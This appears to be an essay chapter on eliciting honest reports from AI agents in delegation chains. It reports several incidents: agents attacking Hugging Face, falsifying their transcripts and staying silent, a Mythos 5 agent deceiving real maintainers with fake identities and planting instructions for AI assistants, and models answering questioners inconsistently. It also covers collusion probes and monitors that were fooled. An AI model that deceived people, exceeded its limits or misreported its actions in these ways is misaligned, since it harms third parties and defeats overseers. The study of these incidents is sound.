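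An honest answer from an agent like this would have exposed the attack. The overseers could have asked one of the 700 participants whether it was doing anything outside its task, without first finding the coordinator or reconstructing a delegation chain. The searches covered too few transcripts to show what proportion of participants would have answered "yes", but a handful of honest answers would have been enough.

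The overseers might not have needed to ask these agents what they knew, because the agents stated it in their written reasoning. In its technical report, OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe, and it plans to monitor its models' reasoning more widely. Wijk and colleagues did not assess those guardrails, but they think the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

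No agent alerted a person to the hacking, cheating or other misconduct, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as an authority. Overseers who relied on the agents for a warning would therefore not have received one, even though the agents had the information.

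It is harder to judge whether the agents would have answered honestly. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents reasoned about how to deceive people, although some agents wrote misleading descriptions of malicious material they sent to Hugging Face. Reasoning about how to get past automated checks was very common. An agent might have been honest with an overseer but misled the same overseer if it thought the question was part of the scoring.

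### The agent that declined

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided not to take part. It inferred that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account and had uploaded malicious datasets, perhaps to reach hidden records. It concluded that this was malicious activity and that it should stay away. The investigators paraphrase its reasoning and mark one part of their interpretation as uncertain.

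This agent witnessed the attack. It had not uploaded the datasets or asked anyone else to, so if an overseer had asked only about its own conduct, it could truthfully have given a reassuring answer. If asked what other agents were doing, it could have described the attack and named the account. When agents share a workspace, one outside the delegation chain may know about a harm that the agent at the top has missed.

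Its reasoning also shows that an agent could recognise the harm from what it saw on the system, without instructions from a person. But the refusal left Hugging Face no safer, because the agent did not warn anyone. One example cannot show how common such refusals were. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that attacked, deceived, helped each other or considered raising an alarm, but not for agents that declined.

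Other agents objected to particular steps but continued with the rest. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using stolen credentials. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that had asked obeyed. The agents could therefore restrain each other, but they applied a standard that had already allowed the break-in.

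The agents did not decide to stop the attack. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of them ended at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down but do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Investigators who had to delegate

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. They could not read all of this themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of subagents. They used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for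 free.

This put the investigators in much the same position as an orchestrator. Their agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators read many messages and selected passages themselves and checked what they could, but say they had to defer substantially to the agents. They also say AI agents are often unreliable at this kind of work. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

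The investigators' analysis agents also left things out. An early search for deception missed that the agents in the attack had successfully altered their own records, which the investigators discovered only on their third visit. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, but the analysis agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submitting agent's actions.

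The investigators found no evidence that either analysis agent had lied, but GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that they did not believe it had misled them but could not confirm this.

Some findings depend on these agents more than others. A person can read an agent's statement that the attack was out of scope and judge what it means. But calculating PHASEONE[big]'s share of assignments, and how many runs they reached, required searching far more material than the investigators could read. If an analysis agent missed some assignments, the investigators would unknowingly report the wrong figure. They believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that without AI they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time they had.

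To test how complete their material was, they chose 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent look for the agent that wrote each one. It found or probably found the writer of 99. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity itself because many had pieces missing. The set they had used before the third visit contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack.

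Agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The false entries that investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice. False entries matter less to someone who can question the agent than to someone who can only read the transcripts, provided that the agent answers from what it knows.

### The dispute over access

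OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation.

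OpenAI could redact any information that was not public. The investigators' private report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so the investigators had to paraphrase the others. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained and used HPIM. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

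Critics objected that the team was too small and its remit too narrow, and that it could not experiment on the model responsible for most of the activity. Some argued that nobody should call the result independent when OpenAI could remove material and decide whether to invite the same people back. One compared the terms unfavourably with the access official investigators have after a transport accident. Another thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn, because the agents had begun coordinating before the period the investigators were studying in detail.

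The investigators anticipated part of this criticism. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stand by their substantive claims. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. OpenAI twice invited them back when their data proved inadequate, and they consider its openness an excellent precedent.

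Their admission supports the critics' point about independence, since a company that can refuse the next investigation has some influence over this one, even if it never uses that influence. The objection about dates applies less to the events of July. OpenAI had replaced the package store on July 6, and the transcripts cover the creation of the main board two days later, including its first message. But they cannot show why the agents were so ready to use it. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and the agreement excluded from the investigation how that tendency arose in training.

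## Agents whose code and messages reached strangers

The OpenAI agents recruited one another, and an agent that accepted an assignment knew it had one. In two other sets of cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents wrote code and messages that would work only if a stranger approved, installed or ran them. These strangers were unwitting delegates, since each would carry out a step of an attack without knowing about it. They included people, automatic scanners and AI coding assistants.

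These agents knew they were carrying out an attack, unlike the delegator in the story of the hired guard, but they did not know everyone the attack would reach.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one set of tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the other in environments built by an outside partner. One Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, carried out nearly all the unauthorised actions in AISI's tests and caused the incident in Anthropic's tests that most worries the company.

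### A maintainer pressed to approve malicious code

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Between July 25 and 28, agents in ten of the runs acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

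That agent was looking for an indirect way to reach its assigned target, so it searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to the exercise. According to Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's technical report, the agent found a project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that coincidental matches led the agent to two real developers who had nothing to do with the test.

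The agent proposed a change to the project that looked like a bug fix but contained hidden malicious code. One of the project's maintainers had to approve the change, so the agent researched them and pressed for approval under false identities it had created. One identity posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. The agent also sent messages and files meant to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful programs, and it planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them.

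A maintainer refused the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies an outsider who had warned about the code as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account to discredit him. According to iTnews, the agent then replaced the harmful code with a new version while claiming to have corrected an accident.

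AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. One outsider, who was suspicious, did run the code, but in an isolated environment made for such tests. Willison reproduces a diagram showing that the agent briefly had access to that environment.

If the maintainer had believed the story about a bug fix and approved the change, whoever next installed the project would have received the malicious code. The maintainer could then have sincerely told anyone who asked that the change was safe. An AI assistant that followed the planted instructions might have been equally unable to report an attack, since only the agent at the start of the chain knew what the code was for.

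Other agents taking the same test also became delegates. One Mythos 5 agent publicly posted details of its GitHub account with instructions for reusing it, and later agents found and used both. The later agents knew more than the maintainer did, because the instructions were about the challenge they were all working on. But the first agent could not know which agents would read its instructions or what they would do with the account.

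### A package that ran on fifteen systems

After OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, discloses that its models had breached three real organisations. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that had built the tests, and neither of them knew.

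In two of the incidents, the model acted without help from strangers. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and an internal research model broke into a company's application when it could no longer reach its assigned target. In the third, Mythos 5 read a document in the fictional company's files with instructions for staff to install a certain software package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry most people use to install Python software, so Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name and waited for the fictional company's systems to install it.

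PyPI removed the package within the hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which automatically install new packages to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner exposed its login credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the vendor's database. Anthropic notes that the model did not know this vendor existed when it uploaded the package.

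That explains how the package reached the vendor, but it does not excuse the break-in. Once the scanner had sent back its credentials, the model chose to enter a specific system. It mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. Overseers who questioned the model before it published the package could not have learned the vendor's name, but between the installation and the break-in they could have asked whose credentials it was about to use.

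### What the agents believed about the setting

In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a longer assessment and withdrew part of this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that the command to do so did not work, and then broke into a third party's machine.

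Mythos 5's reasoning shows why the first explanation seemed plausible. Before publishing the package, it considered that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet must be simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. From then on, it explained away most contrary evidence.

Anthropic tested whether the model could have read this evidence correctly by showing each piece on its own to separate instances of Mythos 5. These instances judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly reached that judgement in its reasoning for only three pieces, about 1% of its actions. The model was therefore able to recognise the evidence, but had become committed to a plan that depended on dismissing it.

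Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to settle on the plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model said its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It is therefore hard to believe that the model acted because it thought nothing was real. Only an explicit statement that a system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

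It is less clear what the model had worked out internally. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, an early and unreliable kind of reporter. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the tools indicated that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because their output can be false. If the output was accurate, the model had latent knowledge that contradicted its stated view, and a working solution to ELK would have revealed it. If not, the model's honest answer may have been that the internet was a simulation.

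Anthropic's assessment does not cover AISI's transcripts, so no comparable analysis exists for the agent that targeted the maintainers. AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. iTnews quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but adds that the agent appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, told Country News that the agent had acted with "apparent awareness" that its target was a real person.

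An agent can also believe that a website is real but that the people on it are not. Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incidents, and in some runs Mythos 5 did something severely harmful. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of those runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. In those cases, an overseer who asked only whether the agent was connected to the real internet would have received a correct answer and missed the agent's mistake about the people.

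### What an honest report would have contained

If the overseers had demanded an honest report before each action, the agents could have described their plans in detail, but they could not have identified everyone those plans would affect.

| Planned action | What the agent could have reported | What it had no way to know |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a disguised change to a shared project | The hidden code, the false identities and the accounts it meant to persuade | Who would install the project after an approval |
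| Plant instructions for AI coding assistants | What the instructions would make an assistant do | Which assistants would read them, and whose computers those assistants could use |
| Publish the malicious package | That it would collect credentials from a system that installed it | Which security vendors would scan it, and that one would expose its credentials |
| Leave an account for other agents | How to find and use the account | Which agents would use it, and for what |

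The facts that could be reported would have been reason enough to stop all four actions. Even without the names of a project's users, AISI could see that an agent should not invent people to get malicious code approved. The missing names would matter more for estimating the damage or warning the victims.

The overseers could also have obtained some of the missing facts. The agent knew which developers it planned to write to, and AISI knew who belonged to the exercise. With a list of the accounts the agent planned to contact, AISI could have noticed that they were the wrong people, even if the agent believed they were legitimate targets.

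Mythos 5 took hundreds of actions trying to get an email address and a phone number so that it could register with PyPI, and even looked for money to pay for the number. If Anthropic had asked the model whether it had left the simulation, the model might have sincerely answered "no". The people who built the exercise knew which services they had simulated, so they would have seen from a list of the services it had contacted that something was wrong. Overseers can therefore learn more from an agent's description of its actions than from its opinion about whether those actions are real.

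A conditional question could also have worked, even while Mythos 5 falsely believed it was in a simulation. Asked who would run the package if the internet were real, it might have answered that anyone who installed it would. In its reasoning, it had already called publishing to the real PyPI an attack. That answer would not have identified the 15 systems, but it would have described the possible victims specifically enough for an overseer to refuse.

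### What the models answered when questioned

Anthropic questioned the models after the fact by cutting off a copy of the transcript at some point, inserting a question from a person and recording the model's answers. Researchers asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

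The best time to ask was therefore when the model chose its plan, more than a thousand actions before the harm. Unlike the hired guard, Mythos 5 had its plan early, and it acknowledged the danger less often as it worked. After the system compressed the model's history a second time, the share of answers that acknowledged a possible effect jumped to about 40%. This suggests that the accumulated record of its work had made the model less likely to acknowledge one.

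These percentages depend heavily on the method. Anthropic replayed the run from two points around the choice of plan and asked the model about effects on real people or systems. Only 10% of answers from the unedited replays acknowledged any. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise, a difference that would not appear if the model were reporting honestly.

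When the model admitted some possibility of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it switched to claiming that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% of cases it stopped or reduced what it was doing. Anthropic concludes that at least one of the two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of what the model believed.

Opus 4.7 responded better. In 89% of answers, it said it had recognised that its target was a real company. In 75%, it also claimed to have permission to access the company's systems. When researchers asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company's working systems, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover them. The agent caused this harm directly rather than through a stranger, and it already had the facts it needed, but it had not considered the question of permission until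 somebody asked.

The internal research model said "no" in 225 of 300 answers when asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. An overseer who saw the "no" and knew that the internet connection was real would have had enough information to stop the run.

AISI found a similar weakness in a separate study of cheating, which it defines as taking actions outside a task's permitted scope. Every model it tested tried to cheat, and AISI reports that the models did not reliably disclose this when asked. Ordinary questioning may therefore produce much less than the honest report in the table, which is what a solution to ELK would provide.

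### Test conditions and ordinary use

In both sets of tests, the models were told to attack something. Their developers' cyber filters were off, and no monitoring was set up to catch such behaviour as it happened. None of Anthropic's prompts stated which systems were in scope, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people. Errors in some of AISI's prompts also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. But AISI says these errors do not fully explain the behaviour, because the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

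Experts disagree about how much of the agents' behaviour their instructions explain. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind these incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen routes nobody had authorised, although the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this. Mitchell's explanation accounts for the attacks on technical targets better than it accounts for the false identities, since AISI had asked the agent to solve a challenge on a simulated network and had never told it to deceive anyone.

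AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where people are not telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on its generally available models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Some customers may not have that protection, since iTnews notes that Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation for defensive security work, comes without the filters built into the public version.

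Anthropic's later experiments give some idea of how newer models compare. In simulated security exercises where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour and the models correctly believed that the setting was simulated. Some models also tried to exceed their limits without being instructed to attack. In coding tasks unrelated to security that could not be completed within the permitted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

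Monitoring a model's written reasoning would not necessarily have caught the package. One of Anthropic's monitors, another AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

In ordinary work, agents have legitimate reasons to publish packages, propose changes to shared projects and send messages to people they know little about. Like Mythos 5, they cannot predict who will install their code. An honest report from them may also contain less information than one from Mythos 5 would have in these tests. Mythos 5 could have disclosed that its package stole credentials, but an agent that publishes a useful package without noticing a fault in it has no attack to disclose, and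 it may never learn whose files the fault destroyed.

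## Putting the questions to every model in the chain

When only a delegate knows about a harm, the most direct remedy is to question the delegate as well as the delegator. Suppose again that someone has solved ELK and every model in a delegation chain has its own reporter. If overseers asked, the reporter for the subagent that deleted old files while fetching a results table would then disclose the deletion, even though the orchestrator never learned of it.

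### One reporter for each model

How much work this takes depends on where the delegates come from. In many systems, the subagents are instances of the orchestrator's model. They have the same weights and differ only in their inputs, so a reporter that works for one instance should work for all of them. A model from another company represents information differently and needs its own reporter, as does any helper that a model trains for itself.

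When overseers approve a plan, they cannot question subagents that the orchestrator has not yet started, so they have to ask again at each handover. A subagent may no longer exist once it has returned its answer, so overseers must either question it before it finishes or save its activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) for a reporter to read later.

Separate reporters can reveal any information that a single model has, but they may still miss a danger that can be inferred only by combining information from two models.

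### A solvent delivery on Sunday

Suppose AI agents run a warehouse. A maintenance agent has arranged for an engineer to switch off the ventilation on Sunday to replace a fan. A purchasing agent has booked a solvent delivery for the same day, when workers will pour the solvent from drums into a tank. Without ventilation, the vapour could poison them or catch fire. Each agent has no information about the other's plans. Their orchestrator has received two short answers, "maintenance scheduled" and "delivery confirmed".

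Suppose the warehouse is dangerous whenever solvent arrives on a day when the ventilation is off. The ventilation is off on 1% of days, and solvent arrives on 2%, independently. Both will happen this Sunday, but the maintenance agent knows only about the shutdown and the purchasing agent only about the delivery. When an overseer asks each agent whether the warehouse will be dangerous on Sunday, the maintenance agent puts the risk at 2%, the chance of a delivery, and the purchasing agent puts it at 1%, the chance of a shutdown. Both honestly say that Sunday will probably be safe. The average of their estimates is 1.5% and the higher one is 2%, but the true risk is 100%. Models that overseers judge safe one by one can therefore contribute to a harmful result together.

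An overseer who knows how rare the danger usually is could do better. On an ordinary day the risk is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%. The maintenance agent's estimate is 100 times as high and the purchasing agent's is 50 times as high. Multiplying the usual risk by both increases gives

0.0002 × 100 × 50 = 1

which is correct. But this works only because the agents know two independent facts. If both knew about the ventilation and neither knew about the delivery, each would report 2%, and the same calculation would give an impossible 200%. To combine the estimates properly, the overseer needs to know the facts behind them.

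Collecting every fact would be impractical. If 40 agents each know 1,000 facts about the warehouse, there are 780 million ways to pair a fact from one agent with a fact from another. The overseer could instead ask each agent what it has arranged to change, where and when, and compare the answers for the same place and day. The shutdown and the delivery would both appear under Sunday. This method would miss a danger whose parts are further apart in place or time, such as a blocked drain in one building and a tank that workers empty the next day in another.

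Somebody also has to notice what the entries imply. A person could do this for a short list, but a long one would probably go to another model, and orchestrators did worst at combining results in the SwarmBench tests. If that model does detect the danger, it is the only one that has, so the overseers need an honest report from it too.

### An overseer that knows what the chain knows

Almost three years before the ELK report, Christiano described an overseer that would not need anyone to tell it which facts to combine. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he considered a question-answering system that is better informed than the computation it oversees. He called a family of such systems ascription universal if it contains a better-informed overseer for every computation.

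The overseer's beliefs are the answers it gives. C may not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, if a chess program is trying to win, an observer can work out from its moves which positions it considers good. The observer can also ask how C's output would have differed if some fact had been different. These methods also apply to any part of C, so the overseer has to match what the parts know.

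Christiano defines "better informed" from the point of view of particular judges, who could be the owners of the system. Write E for what the owners expect, E₁ for what the overseer expects and E₂ for the expectations ascribed to C. The overseer is better informed than C if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever the owners learn about what the overseer and C believe, they still expect the overseer's estimate to be right on average. If the overseer puts a risk at 2% and C puts it at 90%, the owners go with 2%.

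Now let C be the warehouse's whole delegation chain. The two agents are parts of C, and the owners trust what each knows about its own work, so the overseer must believe that the ventilation will be off and that the solvent will arrive. Let Φ be the property that the overseer is nearly certain of both facts, and let X be 1 if Sunday is dangerous and 0 if not. The owners trust the overseer about the two facts and know that solvent needs ventilation, so the left side of the equation is close to 1. The right side must then also be close to 1, which means that the overseer expects the danger, whereas an orchestrator could have both facts and fail to draw that conclusion.

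A universal overseer would therefore know about a danger that no part of the chain had recognised, but only if the owners knew that solvent needs ventilation. If they did not, an overseer could satisfy the equation and still call Sunday safe.

A commenter on the essay questioned whether people should trust a judgement made from such a limited point of view. Christiano replied that if someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to do well, people should be fairly happy with it, even though it might cause a chemical disaster that an expert would have foreseen. That may be reasonable for an AI in general, but chemical accidents are the main risk in a solvent warehouse, so the owners should define the overseer from a chemist's point of view.

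*Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) summarises the idea differently: a system is ascription universal if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. The two honest warehouse agents might meet this condition, because their reports can include everything either believes. Meeting it would ensure that the agents hide nothing, but it would not ensure that anyone connects the shutdown with the delivery.

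### Whether a chain can count as one computation

Christiano's definition puts no limit on what C can be. If someone searches through many computations and finds one that can trick the overseer, Christiano suggests treating the whole search as C. He also wants the definition to cover beliefs that develop in a large group of people.

One of Christiano's cases resembles delegation. A process f designs a new reasoning process g, and people trust g because they trust f and f relies on g. An overseer that understands why f relies on g can use those reasons when it examines g. He was tentatively optimistic about this case and worried much more about methods that work without anyone understanding why. A model that hires an existing agent usually knows less about it than a designer would. If the model relies on a security firm only because the firm has a good record, knowing that does not help the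 overseer much.

The owners also have to know what belongs to the chain. If they leave the purchasing agent out of C, the overseer isn't obliged to know about the delivery. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites an experiment in which Makins and colleagues split an attack across several instances of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defenders knew which instances belonged together.

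In principle, then, a whole chain can be C, but Christiano did not claim that any existing system could oversee it this way. One of his candidates was a debate before a human judge, in which AI debaters share the weights and activations of the model they are discussing. He thought none of his practical candidates was likely to be universal without further mechanisms. He also wanted the overseer to be only slightly more powerful than C, so the overseer of a longer chain would need more computing power.

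### Experiments that read several agents together

Researchers have begun to read the activations of several agents at once to detect secret collusion, in which some agents work together towards a result the operator has not approved. This is a narrower aim than finding out everything the agents know. Their main tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether something is true of the model. A probe is much simpler than a reporter because it answers only the question it was built for.

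Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on simulated committees of four agents. Two of the agents had instructions to steer the vote towards a worse option and could plan in a private channel. The probes scored each agent by how closely its activations resembled a colluder's. Rose and colleagues then combined the scores, for example by taking the highest one, or by subtracting the average of the lower two from the average of the higher two. Other methods used all the agents' activations together. One joined the activations into a single list and trained a classifier on it, and another measured how similar the agents' activations were.

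The researchers trained the methods on the committees, then applied them without retraining to six other kinds of task, including code review and news writing. They also tested them on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner through innocent-sounding conversation. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B, one of the four models. Each figure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run, so guessing would give 0.5.

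| Test | Highest score | Higher two minus lower two | All activations in one list | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six other kinds of task | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| The same tasks with eight agents, four of them colluding | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collusion without instructions | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

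In groups of four, reading the agents together had no consistent advantage over combining their separate scores. The single list did best in larger groups and when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues had expected that no method would be best in every case, since the best test probably depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows in their activations.

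For comparison, the researchers asked language models to detect collusion by reading the conversations. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 collusive blackjack runs after seeing a few examples from the committees. The probes did much better on those games, but a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most collusive runs when few false alarms are allowed. On the six other kinds of task with another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs when limited to false alarms on 1% of honest ones.

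The last row of the table comes closest to harm that nobody planned. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending enough of it to check. Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, and an agent put the collusion into words in only two of those. The researchers do not know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. If they judged badly, there may have been no hidden plan for a reporter to reveal.

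### Did the probes detect a plan or an instruction?

In the committee runs, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the instruction. Rose and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by varying the scenarios and wording. Mohsin and Rahman tested for it directly, using agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it.

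Mohsin and Rahman used a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, in committees of three to eight agents. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A new probe, also trained on examples of refusers, separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input. That test has a weakness, because the probe had not been trained on inputs without those parts.

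Detection also looked too easy when runs were scored after the vote. A rule that checked only whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.990, but it was useless before the vote. The new probe caught 86% of attempts before the vote, with false alarms on 1% of other runs. The best language model monitor, which read the public conversation, caught 25%. Text monitors had little evidence to use, since in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option.

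Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to join, so that they could look for the decision itself. A probe trained on these choices still distinguished colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.73. But it caught only 45% of attempts at the same rate of false alarms, and more training examples did not help. They also trained the goal into some agents' weights and gave them no instruction to collude. The probe that had learned from refusers identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, though at its usual threshold it also raised false alarms in more than a fifth of honest groups.

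The probe's failure to separate colluders from refusers is a serious fault if it is used as an alarm, but it matters less if overseers use the probe to decide which agents to question, because an agent that received the instruction and refused can report it. Similarly, the agent that stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face could have described what the others were doing.

The methods transferred unevenly to new settings. Probes trained on committees ranked code review runs almost perfectly (0.994), but a threshold set to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5%. When agents colluded without being told to, Mohsin and Rahman's probe detected it no better than chance, while a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89. The agents in those records discussed the collusion openly, unlike those in Rose and colleagues' version of the same set-up.

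None of these experiments tests the warehouse problem. The maintenance and purchasing agents are not colluding, so even a perfect collusion probe would give both a low score. A classifier that read both agents' activations might learn to recognise a shutdown together with a solvent delivery, but somebody would have to foresee that danger and train the classifier on it. Separate reporters that state facts in plain language are more promising for unforeseen dangers, because a person or model with general knowledge can combine those facts.

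### Delegates that no reporter can read

Reporters and probes need access to a model's activations, which companies that sell a model as an online service usually do not provide. Rose and colleagues answer that these companies can still run probes on their own models. Operators also have access when they run open-weight models themselves, and outside evaluators may get it before a release. A chain that includes models from two companies is harder, because a combined reader would need both sets of activations in one place. With separate reporters, each company could keep its activations and share only the answers.

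A person has no activations to read. Overseers can interview a security guard, but he may lie, and solving ELK for models would not make him honest. They can check his work without relying on his answers, for example by having a jeweller examine the diamond, and they can ask the model what it told the guard to do.

Ordinary software raises a different difficulty, because it may have no beliefs to ask about. A commenter on Christiano's essay asked whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition. Christiano replied that he did not assume there was any fact about what such a program believes. In his view, people may ascribe any beliefs they like to it, and the overseer only has to match the ones that are accurate because of work the program does. If a timer, rather than a maintenance agent, switches off the warehouse's ventilation, the overseer can't question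 it but can read its settings and add the shutdown to the list for Sunday. If the program runs on another company's computers, the overseer may have to rely on that company's records.

Questioning every model also takes more work as chains grow. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that when a system handles overlapping requests from many users, failures can generate thousands of explanations, one for each component's behaviour. Each may show why a component took one step but not why the whole sequence failed.

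Forty agents can form about a trillion subgroups, but Mohsin and Rahman did not have to check them all to find the one with the most suspicious collusion scores. The most suspicious subgroup of any given size consists of the agents with the highest scores, so they only had to sort the agents by score and compare one subgroup of each size. This shortcut does not work for jointly held knowledge, because two agents that each hold part of the dangerous knowledge may both have low scores.

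Overseers could save money by questioning a random sample of agents. That would probably have exposed the attack on Hugging Face, because hundreds of agents knew about it. But if only two of 1,200 agents hold the facts that together reveal a danger, overseers who question 120 at random have about a 1% chance of questioning both.

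## Making the delegator answer for its delegates

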